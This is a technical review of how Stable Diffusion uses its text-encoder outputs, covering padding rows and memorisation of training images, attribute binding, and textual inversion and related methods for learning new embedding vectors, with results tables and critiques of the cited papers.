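Because the U-Net accepts any 77 × 768 matrix, a researcher can overwrite chosen rows of the encoder output, generate an image from the same random noise, and compare it with the original. Below, the word rows are the encoder's outputs at the prompt's words, the end-of-text row is its output at the first end-of-text token, and the padding rows are its outputs at the copies of that token that fill the remaining positions.

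### Prompts that reproduce training images

The prompt "Mothers influence on her young hippo" makes Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nearly the same training image whatever noise it starts from. Researchers call this memorisation and worry about it because training images can be private or copyrighted. Memorised prompts are also convenient for experiments, because the image hardly varies without an intervention, so any effect of one is easy to see.

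Kim and No assembled 458 such prompts. Ryan Webster had labelled 86 of them in an earlier study as producing exact copies. The other 372 come from a larger collection, MemBench. Each of these had to closely reproduce a single training image under ten random seeds, which set the starting noise. The main score is SSCD, which compares the vectors that a copy-detection network produces for two pictures. Near-copies score close to 1 and unrelated pictures close to 0. Kim and No compared each picture made from an altered encoder output with the picture made from the unaltered output, and averaged the scores over ten seeds.

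| Change to the encoder output | Mean SSCD |
|---|---|
| End-of-text row set to zero | 0.95 |
| Padding rows replaced by the end-of-text row | 0.85 |
| Word rows and end-of-text row replaced by the average padding row | 0.50 |
| Word rows and padding rows replaced by the end-of-text row | 0.49 |
| Word rows set to zero | 0.42 |
| Padding rows set to zero | 0.07 |
| End-of-text row and padding rows set to zero | 0.04 |

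Zeroing the padding rows destroys the copy, while zeroing the end-of-text row changes almost nothing, even though that is the only row CLIP's training optimised directly.

Kim and No attribute this to repetition. The padding rows are nearly identical to the end-of-text row, so their weights add up in cross-attention. The memorised prompts in the two source collections average 15 to 20 tokens, which leaves 55 to 60 padding rows. Zeroing the end-of-text row therefore removes only one of many copies of the summary.

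I find this account of the redundancy convincing, but the table doesn't fully support two of the paper's conclusions. Kim and No write that the word rows have minimal influence on memorisation, but zeroing those rows lowers the score to 0.42, below the 0.5 they require to count an output as memorised. They also describe the effect of zeroing the padding as a collapse, but the CLIPScore (the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt) was 0.29 after that change, the same as after zeroing the word rows, and 0.32 when only the end-of-text row was zeroed. With the padding zeroed, the model stopped copying the training image, but on average its pictures still fitted the prompt fairly well.

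### Two remedies and what they cost

The first remedy pads the prompt with exclamation-mark tokens and zeroes the end-of-text row. The second keeps the usual padding but zeroes 70 per cent of the padding rows, starting next to the end-of-text row. Neither requires retraining or a way to detect memorised prompts.

| Method, on the 458 prompts | SSCD | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| "!" as padding, end-of-text row zeroed | 0.08 | 0.31 |
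| "!" as padding only | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 70 per cent of padding rows zeroed | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Earlier method: rescaled cross-attention | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Earlier method: random tokens added to the prompt | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The last line shows that adding random tokens left most of the copy intact, while changing the padding removed nearly all of it without changing the words. The first remedy also made the output vary with the seed again. LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, rose from 0.04 to 0.67 for pictures generated from different seeds.

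The result is weaker on prompts that did not pass the strict filter. On all 500 of Webster's candidate prompts, the mean SSCD was 0.39 with the first remedy and 0.20 with rescaled cross-attention, though rescaling had a lower CLIPScore (0.26 against 0.29). Kim and No consider this set unreliable because some of its prompts reproduce an image only under certain seeds. On the 3,000 prompts of MemBench, the two methods had similar mean SSCDs of 0.16 and 0.15.

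To check for side effects, Kim and No tested the remedies on 1,500 prompts that are not memorised, 500 each from MS-COCO, the web captions of LAION, and Lexica, a collection of prompts written by users. The remedies barely changed the average scores. The CLIPScore was 0.35 with the original encoder output and 0.34 or 0.35 with the remedies, while a score for visual appeal was 5.47 originally and between 5.41 and 5.49 afterwards. Kim and No report no SSCD for these prompts, though, so the pictures may still have changed a good deal.

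The appendix reports that these prompts were between 5 and 40 tokens long, so they had about as much padding as the memorised ones. Repetition of the end-of-text row therefore can't explain why the model memorised one image and not another. Some other cause, such as many copies of the same picture in the training data, must determine which images the model memorises. Repetition of the end-of-text row may then strengthen the effect.

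### Does the padding explain version 2.1?

Exact copies are much rarer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and Kim and No name the change of padding as the main reason. Webster's list for version 2 has only 4 prompts that produce exact copies. But it has 215 that reproduce a template, meaning a layout shared by many training images in which some details vary. The corresponding number for version 1 is 219. If repeated end-of-text rows were the main cause of memorisation in general, template copies should have become rarer too. (Such counts also depend on how hard someone searched, so they are only rough evidence.)

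Too much else changed between the versions to identify the padding as the cause. Researchers usually attribute the difference to the removal of duplicate images from the training data. Kim and No reply that earlier work found deduplication insufficient to eliminate memorisation, but deduplication could still explain most of the difference here. The text encoder and the layer that the U-Net reads also changed, and it is not certain that every copy of 2.1 pads differently.

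The experiments on version 1.4 also don't show whether the U-Net would have learned to reproduce an image with different padding. They show that the model needs the usual padding rows to reproduce the image, but the U-Net learned to do so with those rows as its input. Answering the question would require training the same model twice on the same data, changing only the padding token.

### Padding in ordinary prompts

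In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) concluded that image models with a frozen text encoder, such as Stable Diffusion 2, ignore their padding. They encoded a prompt made entirely of padding to obtain "clean" padding rows, which contain nothing about the user's prompt. They then replaced either the padding rows or the prompt's own rows with these clean rows, using 500 prompts and ten seeds per prompt.

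In Stable Diffusion 2, clean padding left both the CLIPScore and the set of pictures almost unchanged. KID, which like FID measures the distance between two sets of images, was 0.02 with clean padding and 31.09 when only the original padding rows remained. The result reversed in LLaMA-UNet, whose developers had trained the text encoder for image generation. KID was 0.48 with the padding rows alone and 7.37 with the prompt's rows alone, so the encoder had learned to put useful information into the padding.

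This result conflicts with Kim and No's less than their claim of a contradiction suggests, because Toker and colleagues did not test version 1.x. If version 2 really pads with another token, its padding rows are not copies of the end-of-text row and there is nothing to multiply. The studies also used different prompts. On ordinary prompts, Kim and No could zero 70 per cent of the padding rows with hardly any loss of CLIPScore.

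In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024), Yi, Li and colleagues give better evidence on ordinary prompts in version 1.x. They took 3,000 pairs of prompts for version 1.5, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", and swapped the end-of-text and padding rows within each pair. The picture usually showed the object from the prompt that supplied those rows, though a colour sometimes came from the prompt that supplied the words. They scored the pictures with BLIP-VQA, in which a vision-language model answers questions about whether the picture shows what a prompt describes. The mean score was 0.44 for the prompt that supplied the end-of-text and padding rows and 0.33 for the prompt that supplied the words.

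The paper uses "[EOS]" to mean the end-of-text token and the padding together. Kim and No cite it as evidence that the single end-of-text row is important, but the experiment swapped 60 or 70 rows at once. When they swapped only the end-of-text row between two prompts, they saw no effect. Swapping the padding as well produced a picture that matched the other prompt.

Yi and colleagues also tested whether the number of these rows matters by repeating the words of each prompt, leaving less room for padding. The pictures shifted towards the prompt that supplied the words, which supports the repetition account in cases other than memorisation. They note that the first few end-of-text positions seem to have more influence than later ones.

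| | Kim and No | Yi and colleagues | Toker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion version | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2, XL and 3 (and three other models) |
| Prompts | mostly memorised | ordinary | ordinary |
| End-of-text row and padding | separate | together | separate |
| Replacement | zeros, or rows of the same prompt | rows of another prompt, zeros or noise | rows of an all-padding prompt |
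| Main comparison | with the original picture | with the prompt | with the prompt, and between sets of pictures |

If an intervention turned one picture of a bicycle into a different picture of a bicycle, SSCD would fall sharply, while CLIPScore would stay the same and KID might too.

### When the text has its effect

The text influences the image mostly in the early denoising steps. Exchanging the end-of-text and padding rows during only the first few of 50 steps had nearly the same effect as exchanging them throughout. Yi and colleagues also removed the prompt partway through denoising. On MS-COCO captions, the CLIPScore (multiplied by 100) was 31.0 with the prompt present throughout, 30.5 with it present for about the first 20 steps, 28.2 for about the first 10, and 16.7 without it. They attribute this to denoising settling the overall shapes first and filling in texture later, by which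 time the picture already matches the text.

Another experiment exchanged the rows separately for the keys and the values in the U-Net's cross-attention. When only the keys were computed from the exchanged rows, the picture still matched the prompt that supplied the words, with a BLIP-VQA score of 0.71 against 0.24 for the other prompt. When only the values were, the scores were 0.37 and 0.40. These rows therefore affect the picture mainly through the values they contribute at each location, and much less through how strongly each location attends to them. One reason may be that the start token takes more than 90 per cent of the attention weight on average.

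### What a zeroed row can show

Setting a row to zero does not remove it from cross-attention. Its key and value become zero, so its score is 0 at every location and it enters the softmax as $e^0=1$.

Suppose that at some location the start token has a score of 4 and each of 70 padding rows has a score of −3, and ignore the other positions. The padding rows together then have

$$\frac{70\,e^{-3}}{e^{4}+70\,e^{-3}}\approx 6\%$$

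of the weight. After zeroing, their share is $70/(e^4+70)\approx 56$ per cent, and all of it goes to a vector of zeros. The start token's share drops from 94 to 44 per cent even though nobody changed its row. The intervention has weakened everything else the text contributes at that location, in addition to deleting the padding's content. With positive scores for the padding, zeroing would have the opposite effect on the other rows.

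The choice of filler changes the result. When Yi and colleagues overwrote the end-of-text and padding rows of ordinary prompts, the BLIP-VQA score fell from 0.90 to 0.54 with zeros and to 0.36 with random noise. Overwriting the word rows instead gave similar scores with either filler (0.75 with zeros and 0.77 with noise). The noise results alone would make the word rows seem much less informative on their own than they are.

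Clean padding is a milder filler because each row is a real encoder output, although the encoder would not produce the mixed matrix from a prompt. Another option is to exclude a position from the softmax, but this would also be unfamiliar input for the version 1.x U-Net, which has always had 77 positions to attend to.

These experiments are more informative when the picture barely changes, because the remaining rows must then be enough to produce it. Zeroing the end-of-text row gave a score of 0.95, so the other 76 rows are enough. The end-of-text row may still have an effect, since near-copies of it remained. If the picture changes a lot, the cause may be the missing information or the unusual input. For memorised prompts, padding with exclamation marks gives the U-Net ordinary encoder outputs instead of zeros, and SSCD still fell to 0.14. Unusual input alone therefore can't explain the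 SSCD of 0.07 with zeroed padding.

### A token before encoding and the row at its position

Replacing a word before encoding changes the row at its position and potentially every row after it, while overwriting its row after encoding changes only that row. The finding that a copy partly survives without any of the word rows is therefore compatible with earlier studies of memorisation, which found trigger tokens, single words in a prompt whose replacement changes the picture completely.

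Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *TIE*, measured how early information about an attribute, such as a colour word, moves to later positions in the CLIP text encoder. Blocking attention to the attribute in the first layer raised the rate at which the requested attribute or object was missing from the picture by 58.5 percentage points. Blocking it in a middle layer raised the rate by only 1.0 point, presumably because later positions already contained the necessary information. The size of the change to the encoder output poorly predicted its effect on the picture. Blocking attention to function words in the first layer changed the output 8.4 times as much as blocking attention to the attribute, but raised the rate by only 1.5 points.

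*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023), a method for editing facts, depends on the same movement of information. It changes the weights of one layer of the text encoder so that, for example, "The President of the United States" produces pictures of a different person. It finds the new weights by optimising the internal vector at the last word of the subject, here "States", until the output at the end-of-text token resembles the output for the new person's name. On the paper's own set of 100 edits, 93 per cent of the pictures for the edited prompt showed the intended result. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the padding positions can also gather information from all the other tokens, although Arad and colleagues state that only the end-of-text token can.

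A token's importance before encoding therefore does not predict the importance of the row at its position afterwards. Deleting words one at a time can identify the word responsible for a picture, but not which row an optimiser should change. Nor does an important row imply that the user typed an important word at that position, since padding rows can be decisive in a memorised prompt.

The word rows still have some influence of their own. Hong and colleagues slightly rotated the output vectors of attributes and objects without changing their lengths, a much gentler change than zeroing them. Rotating them towards the average direction of CLIP's vectors raised the rate of missing concepts from 27.3 to 35.7 per cent. Rotating them away from it lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent, and random rotations of the same size had almost no effect.

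### Word order and attributes

If the end-of-text row and its copies largely determine the picture, then anything that row fails to record, such as word order, may be lost from the picture. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) summarises results from Winoground, a test with pairs of captions that use the same words in different orders. Models like CLIP match these captions to the right pictures only slightly more often than chance.

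Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, located the loss inside a smaller CLIP text encoder and found the same overall pattern in the larger ViT-L/14. They changed one spatial relation in a caption, for example "on" to "beneath", and tested whether a linear classifier trained on unedited captions could identify the new relation. The scores below are the classifier's accuracy minus chance, for 16 relations.

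| Input to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Output at the relation word | 0.93 |
| Counts of the words in the caption | 0.37 |
| Output at the end-of-text token | 0.07 |

A position can reach the first score just by retaining its own word, so that score is less impressive than it looks. The last score is strikingly low, since a plain list of word counts does five times as well. In another test, the classifier used the end-of-text output to tell captions such as "cat on mat" from "mat on cat". It was right 57.4 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Garg and Shani warn that part of this result may come from one word order being more plausible.

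Which attribute belongs to which object is a similar problem. A caption for "a red car and a blue dog" contains the same words as one for "a blue car and a red dog". Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculates how little contrastive training rewards a model for telling them apart. Take any scoring function $S$ and average its scores over all captions with the same words, so that the new function $\bar S$ cannot tell who has which colour. In a simplified version of CLIP's loss with one wrong caption per image,

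$$L(\bar S)-L(S)\;\le\;(\pi+\pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2+e^{-(\Delta-2R)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ is the share that happen to use the same words. The last term is small if captions with different words are easy to tell apart ($\Delta$ large) and scores vary little among captions with the same words ($R$ small). If one wrong caption in 10,000 uses the same words, the first term is about 0.00007, while guessing between two captions gives a loss of 0.69. The exact figure does not carry over to CLIP, which compares each image with thousands of captions at once, but web captions rarely come with a swapped version.

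Lo measured the distance between the vectors for a caption and its swapped version in 18 text encoders. The two vectors could be farther apart. Their distance was only 25 to 35 per cent of the maximum possible if both stayed as close as they were to the vector for a neutral list of the same words. NegCLIP, whose training included swapped captions, came closest to the maximum.

Hong and colleagues sorted 220 pictures generated from prompts with two coloured or textured objects, and found that the object named second more often had a wrong or missing attribute. They then edited the encoder output, moving the rows of an object and its attribute closer together, pushing unrelated rows apart, and strengthening the rows of concepts likely to go missing. With the same prompts and weights, this raised SDXL's BLIP-VQA score for colours from 0.59 to 0.70. So the U-Net can draw some combinations of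 colours and objects that it does not reliably draw from CLIP's unedited output. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a newer model that also uses CLIP text encoders, improved much less, from 0.777 to 0.783.

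## Experiments that learn new vectors

Overwriting rows of the encoder output can show which rows matter, but a researcher still has to choose the new values. Gradient descent can find values instead, by adjusting one or more vectors until the model's pictures resemble a few photographs or score highly on some measure.

### How textual inversion works

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) introduced textual inversion in *An Image is Worth One Word*. The method learns a single token vector for something hard to describe, such as a particular teapot. The user supplies three to five photographs of it in varied settings and adds a placeholder word, written $S_*$, to the vocabulary.

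1. The placeholder's token vector $v$ starts as a copy of the vector for a rough one-word description, such as "sculpture" or "cat".
2. The program picks a photograph and a neutral sentence with the placeholder in it, such as "A photo of $S_*$" or "A rendition of $S_*$".
3. It adds random noise to the photograph's latent, and the model predicts that noise with the sentence as its prompt.
4. It computes the gradient of the squared error back through the U-Net and the text encoder, and moves $v$ a small step. Every other number in the model stays fixed.
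5. It repeats steps 2 to 4. Gal and colleagues used 5,000 repetitions, which took about two hours on two graphics cards.

The vector that comes out approximates

$$v_*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(v))\rVert^2\,\right],$$

where $c(v)$ is the encoder output for the sampled sentence. Apart from what the optimiser adjusts, this is the U-Net's own training loss. Afterwards the user can write $S_*$ into any prompt, for example "an oil painting of $S_*$". With training sentences of the form "A painting in the style of $S_*$", the same procedure learns a style.

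To compare ordinary words with the learned vector, Gal and colleagues showed people four photographs of each object and asked for descriptions from which an artist could recreate it. They collected five descriptions of up to 12 words and five of up to 30 words per object. Pictures made from these descriptions resembled the objects less than pictures made with the learned vector did. The descriptions usually covered the main features but missed details such as a teapot's colour pattern, and people found some objects, such as a skull-shaped mug, very hard to describe.

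These experiments used an older latent diffusion model with 1.4 billion parameters and a BERT-style text encoder trained together with the U-Net. The measurements therefore don't come from CLIP, although later studies repeated the method on Stable Diffusion.

### Likeness and editability

A learned vector should reproduce the object and still let the rest of the prompt affect the picture. Gal and colleagues measured likeness to the object by generating 64 pictures from "A photo of $S_*$" and averaging their CLIP similarity to the training photographs. To measure editability, they used prompts such as "A photo of $S_*$ on the moon" and "Elmo holding a $S_*$". For each prompt, they averaged the CLIP vectors of 64 pictures and compared the result with the CLIP vector of the prompt without the placeholder. A picture of the moon without the object would score well on editability, so that score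 is only meaningful alongside the likeness score.

There was a trade-off between how well a vector reproduced the object and how easily it could be combined with other text. Vectors that stayed near ordinary words were easier to combine but missed details of the object. Moving farther away improved the likeness, but the vector then often overrode the rest of the prompt. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was enough to shift this balance. Penalizing distance from the starting word also kept the vector editable but reduced the likeness. People's rankings in a survey with 1,200 responses showed the same trade-off.

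Giving the object two or three vectors did not help. By the relaxation bound, the lowest possible training loss with three vectors is no higher than with one, but likeness stayed about the same and editability was considerably worse. The loss only measures how well the model reconstructs the photographs from neutral sentences, so it doesn't penalise a vector that would make the model ignore "on the moon" in a prompt. *Compositional Inversion for Stable Diffusion Models* (2023) similarly attributes the problem to the new vector interacting too little with other concepts during training. To fix this, it uses the vectors of common words such as "dog", "car" and "chair" as attractors for the search.

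These experiments also measured likeness fairly leniently, using CLIP similarity, which is not very sensitive to exact shape. The learned vectors scored about as well as real photographs drawn at random from the training set, but Gal and colleagues warn that their method often captures an object's general character without its precise form.

### One vector for each layer

Every cross-attention layer of the U-Net normally receives the same encoder output. In *P+*, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) gave each of the 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 a separate encoder output. Their version of textual inversion learns 16 token vectors, one for each layer (12,288 numbers in total), and encodes the prompt separately with each vector.

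The first test used words. When the low-resolution layers received "green lizard" and the high-resolution layers received "red cube", the model drew a red lizard. Swapping the prompts gave a green cube. The low-resolution layers apparently determine the object and its shape, while the high-resolution layers determine the colour. In a larger test with 64 pairs of prompts, the object changed once the low-resolution layers had the second prompt, but the colour changed fully only when all layers had it.

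Using different learned vectors for different layers lets a user combine the shape of one photographed object with the surface of another, such as the shape of a cat statue with the material of a skull mug. A single prompt gives every layer the same instructions. However, the lizard experiment used ordinary text, so the extra control comes partly from separating the layers and not only from searching over vectors.

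In tests on 15 objects, pictures made with the 16 vectors looked more like the object and matched the prompt better than pictures made with a single vector. Participants in a user study preferred the 16-vector pictures 76 per cent of the time for likeness and 73 per cent for match with the prompt. Training the 16 vectors took 500 steps and about 15 minutes, compared with 5,000 steps and about 80 minutes for the single vector. Sixteen vectors trained on one photograph gave a better likeness than a single vector trained on all the photographs.

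The comparison changes two things at once, because the 16 vectors were also trained for a tenth as many steps. When Voynov and colleagues stopped ordinary textual inversion after 500 steps as well, its pictures matched the prompts better but resembled the objects less. Early stopping may therefore explain part of the improvement in following prompts, but not the improvement in likeness.

The 16 vectors share one position in the prompt, and each goes to a different layer. Gal and colleagues put their extra vectors at additional positions in one prompt, which may explain why this result differs from their finding that extra vectors made editing harder.

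### Changing the empty prompt or the encoder output

Null-text inversion, a 2022 method by Ron Mokady and colleagues, adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt. Voynov and colleagues describe its purpose as bringing real photographs into a diffusion model so that a text-based tool can edit them. The method works because guidance makes the output depend on the empty-prompt prediction. At a guidance scale of 7.5, raising that prediction by 0.01 lowers the guided prediction by 0.065. An optimiser can therefore adjust the embedding to reproduce a photograph without changing the caption, and the user can then edit a word in the caption. Rewording the caption to fit the photograph more closely would change the text that the user wants to edit.

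Imagic, another editing method from 2022, optimises the encoder output to fit a photograph. Because it also fine-tunes the model's weights, its results don't show how much a new embedding can do on its own. Voynov and colleagues note that this fine-tuning takes a lot of computation.

In *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts*, Deckers, Peters and Potthast (2023) optimised the encoder output $C$ for an ordinary prompt while keeping the model's weights fixed. They generated a picture, scored it, and followed the gradient of the score back through the whole generation process to $C$. They found that optimising the empty prompt's embedding as well helped. The score can be anything with a computable gradient, such as sharpness or a prediction of how attractive people will find the picture. Users often try to get the same effect with phrases like "award-winning", but gradient descent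 allows finer control than adding or removing a phrase because it can change $C$ by any amount.

In one test, they optimised the attractiveness score for a prompt about rock monoliths using a single seed, then measured the score with 65 different seeds. It rose for those too, so the optimised matrix had not just adapted to one noise pattern, but the test covered only one prompt. When they optimised for too long, the sharpness score led to visible artefacts, and the attractiveness score could lead to pictures that no longer fitted the prompt.

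A second tool lets the user pick from five variations of the current picture, each made by moving $C$ a short way towards the output for a random prompt. Eight people tried it for 20 rounds and spent another 20 rounds rewriting prompts. Six preferred the picture they had made with the variations. Their preferences seemed to change with a different seed, though, so these edits were less robust than those made by optimising a score.

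The third tool is for when a user likes something in one picture but can't say what it is, which makes it hard to keep by rewording the prompt when the seed changes. Deckers and colleagues optimise $C$ so that other seeds reproduce the picture, starting with noise close to the original and gradually moving away from it. In a simplified test, a prompt for a ball of a single colour had produced a blue one. They allowed $C$ to move only along the path between this prompt and the same prompt with "blue" added, and it moved towards "blue". When all of $C$ could change, the method found the general direction but was imprecise, especially for complex prompts.

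They also report that Stable Diffusion produces corrupted images when the length of the embedding is outside a certain range. They attribute this to CLIP's training with cosine similarity. A more direct explanation is that the U-Net never saw rows far from the encoder's thin shell in training. To stay near the right length, Deckers and colleagues interpolate between two outputs along an arc:

$$\mathrm{slerp}(a,b;\alpha)=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,a+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,b,$$

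where $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $b$. For two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5, the formula gives each a weight of 0.577 at the halfway point instead of 0.5, which restores the length from 24.0 to 27.7.

### Vectors fifty times too long

Nothing constrains the length of a token vector in the same way. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, found that textual inversion often produces vectors longer than 20, whereas ordinary token vectors have a length of about 0.4. Voynov and colleagues had made a related observation in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where textual inversion vectors always lay in regions much emptier than those around real tokens.

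The usual optimiser settings partly explain this. Kim and colleagues trained their textual-inversion baseline with a common base learning rate, 0.005. AdamW, the usual optimiser, changes each number by roughly the learning rate in its first step, so a vector of 768 numbers moves by about $0.005\times\sqrt{768}\approx 0.14$, a third of an ordinary token's length. They also multiplied the rate by the batch size of 4, and at the resulting rate of 0.02 the first step has a length of about 0.55, more than an ordinary token's full length. After a few hundred steps, a vector can easily end up far outside the vocabulary, even if representing the object didn't require it.

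Excess length hurts in two ways. The text encoder adds a position vector $p$ to the token vector and normalises the sum before the first attention step. If the token vector has length $m$ and direction $u$, then

$$\mathrm{Norm}(mu+p)=\mathrm{Norm}\!\left(u+\frac{p}{m}\right),$$

because normalisation removes the overall scale. Going from 0.4 to 20 makes the contribution of the position 50 times smaller. Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier to recover a token's position from the normalised sum. It was right every time for ordinary tokens and almost never for vectors from textual inversion.

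The second problem arises in the layers that follow. Each layer adds an update to the vector, and since it computes the update from a normalised input, the update cannot exceed some fixed length $B$. A vector $x$ longer than $B$ can therefore turn by at most

$$\arcsin\!\left(\frac{B}{\lVert x\rVert}\right).$$

If $B$ were 5, a vector of length 20 could turn by no more than 14.5 degrees in one layer. The encoder relies on such updates to add information from the rest of the prompt to the vector. In the actual encoder, learned vectors turned by an average of 21.3 degrees per layer, compared with 33.5 degrees for vectors that Kim and colleagues trained at normal length. The learned vectors therefore turned about a third less, which is a substantial difference but hardly supports their description of the layers as acting almost like an identity mapping.

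Their own method, directional textual inversion, fixes the new vector's length at the vocabulary's average and trains only its direction. It also pulls the direction gently towards the word for the object's class, such as "dog". They tested it on SDXL with 40 prompts and four seeds per object. In the scores below, likeness is similarity to the photographs, measured with DINOv2, an image encoder. The other column is the match with the prompt, measured with SigLIP, a relative of CLIP.

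| Method | Likeness | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.561 | 0.292 |
| Textual inversion, vector shortened afterwards | 0.243 | 0.466 |
| CrossInit, an earlier improvement | 0.545 | 0.464 |
| Directional, no pull | 0.507 | 0.436 |
| Directional, standard pull | 0.450 | 0.522 |
| Directional, pull five times stronger | 0.278 | 0.688 |
| Directional, standard pull, length fixed at 5 | 0.383 | 0.373 |

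The length of a learned vector matters. Fixing it at 5 during training, with everything else the same, gave worse scores in both columns than the ordinary length. Shortening a vector after training destroyed much of the likeness, so the optimiser had found a direction that worked well only at its original length.

According to the paper's abstract, the method maintains likeness, but on SDXL likeness fell from 0.561 to 0.450. A stronger pull towards the class word improves the match with the prompt but reduces likeness, the same trade-off that Gal and colleagues found. CrossInit, which starts from the text encoder's output for the class word and adds a penalty, scored better on both measures than the directional method without the pull.

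The results were better on two sizes of SANA 1.5, a newer model that uses a language model as its text encoder. The match with the prompt was more than 0.1 higher than with textual inversion, while likeness differed by less than 0.01. In a survey of 100 people, the directional method came first on both questions.

### Working vectors next to unrelated words

If a learned vector were a new word in the usual sense, one would expect the vector for a sombrero to lie near "hat". Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, tested this by forcing vectors to stay near a chosen word, the anchor. They required

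$$\frac{\lVert v-e_{\text{anchor}}\rVert}{\min_{w\neq\text{anchor}}\lVert e_w-e_{\text{anchor}}\rVert}\;\le\;\delta.$$

The denominator is the distance from the anchor to the nearest other token. Whenever a training step took $v$ outside this ball, it was moved back to the surface. With $\delta=0.5$, $v$ is never farther than halfway to another token, so projecting it to the nearest token always returns the anchor.

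The experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate pictures, OWL-v2 to find objects in pictures, and a CLIP model from the Data Filtering Networks project to classify pictures. The concepts came from four image collections (ImageNet, DreamBooth, COCO and PASCAL VOC), with 10 concepts drawn at random from each collection and eight training images per concept. Each concept was paired with 10 anchors and four values of $\delta$ (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1). Across the three models, this makes $40\times10\times4\times3=4{,}800$ learned vectors, each trained for 1,000 steps.

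Performance rose with $\delta$ and levelled off at 0.5 in all three models. Trabucco and colleagues write that performance does not improve beyond $\delta=1$, but they tested no larger value. One vector whose nearest token was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase. At $\delta=0.5$, vectors near unrelated anchors did about as well as vectors near the concept's own name, and different anchors sometimes led to nearly identical pictures.

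This result shows that textual inversion doesn't require vectors much longer than ordinary token vectors. If ordinary token vectors all have roughly length $r$, no two are more than $2r$ apart, so a ball with $\delta=0.5$ has a radius of at most $r$, and every vector in it is shorter than about $2r$. Vectors learned inside such a ball still made the model draw the right kind of object.

However, the test was easier than the one Gal and colleagues set. A CLIP model had to pick the right concept for each generated picture from the labels for that image collection, so a vector for a cup only had to produce a recognisable cup, not a particular one. Each anchor was also the name of a concept or the single token closest to it. The paper concludes that solutions exist near any prompt, but it tested only 40 nouns and no verbs, punctuation marks or word fragments.

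Khashabi and colleagues had found much the same in GPT-2, where prompt vectors could be trained to stay closest to the tokens of almost any chosen text. Keeping the vectors near a correct description of the task lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 per cent compared with unconstrained vectors, about as much as keeping them near an irrelevant text. One prompt that sorted film reviews into five grades was nearest to a line of computer code, and its accuracy was 50.5 per cent, compared with an average of 50.3 per cent for unconstrained vectors.

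Khashabi and colleagues found it hard to keep both the accuracy and the chosen text with only four positions in the language model's prompt, but seven or more were usually enough. Trabucco and colleagues trained only one vector at a time. Reprogramming a single noun may be easier than specifying how to classify texts, which would explain why the language model needed more positions.

Learned vectors are meaningful to both image models and GPT-2, even though their nearest words don't explain them. This mismatch could hide misuse, as in an example Khashabi and colleagues imagine, where a company ranks job applicants with a trained prompt vector that discriminates against a minority. The company shows its customers the nearest text, which reads like a fair instruction.

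The nearest words also depend on how distance is measured. Kim and colleagues looked up the tokens nearest to "apple" in the embedding table. By cosine similarity, they were "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg". By Euclidean distance, they included "altrin" and "heartnews". A strange nearest word can therefore result from the measure alone. But this can't explain the findings of Trabucco and colleagues, since they chose the anchors in advance and the vectors still worked.

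### What happens inside the text encoder

Trabucco and colleagues then examined how a vector confined near "strawberry" could produce a sombrero. They stopped the text encoder after different numbers of layers and passed its output to the U-Net. The model drew strawberries when they used only the early layers and a sombrero when they used all of them. They also plotted the internal vector at the pooling position for ten learned concepts. These vectors clustered around the anchor in early layers, and each concept had its own cluster by the last layer.

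The paper concludes that the learned vectors target the final layers. The plots also fit a simpler process in which every layer enlarges a small initial difference until it dominates at the end. All the vectors started close to "strawberry", so their early representations must have been fairly similar. To tell the two explanations apart, one could insert the changed internal vector at a single layer and measure which layers respond to it.

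In unconstrained textual inversion, the long vectors change direction less as they pass through the encoder, so the later layers have less chance to adapt them to the prompt. Vectors confined to a ball depend on those later layers to turn a small deviation from "strawberry" into a sombrero. The same training loss can therefore lead to different mechanisms, depending on how far the vector may move.

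### Poor transfer between models

A word like "dog" works in any model that has it in its vocabulary. To test whether learned vectors also work in other models, Trabucco and colleagues needed to translate between embedding tables, which can have different widths. They took more than 40,000 tokens that two models share and computed the linear map $T$ that best predicts one model's token vectors from the other's.

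This worked well for ordinary words. They left the anchor words out when computing the map, then translated those words, and the results performed nearly as well as the second model's own vectors in almost every case. Random vectors near ordinary words also transferred. Another measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the pattern of similarities among tokens in two tables and equals 1 when the patterns are identical. Its linear version gave values between 0.51 and 0.63 for the three pairs of models.

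Learned vectors lost much of their performance when translated to other models, and they usually failed there when $\delta$ was below 1. *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, mentions exceptions, such as common PASCAL concepts whose vectors transferred from classification to detection.

Part of this failure follows from the design. Write a learned vector as its anchor plus a deviation $\eta$. Because the map is linear,

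$$T(e_{\text{anchor}}+\eta)=T e_{\text{anchor}}+T\eta.$$

Ordinary words transfer well, so the first term lands close to the anchor's vector in the second model. Nine of the ten anchors for each concept were unrelated to it. If only the anchor's meaning survives, a sombrero vector near "strawberry" produces a strawberry, and the concept is lost for the nine unrelated anchors. The transfer scores, which are averaged over all ten anchors, show that the deviation $\eta$ rarely has the same effect in another model. But they may understate how well a vector transfers when it starts at a related word, as in normal textual inversion.

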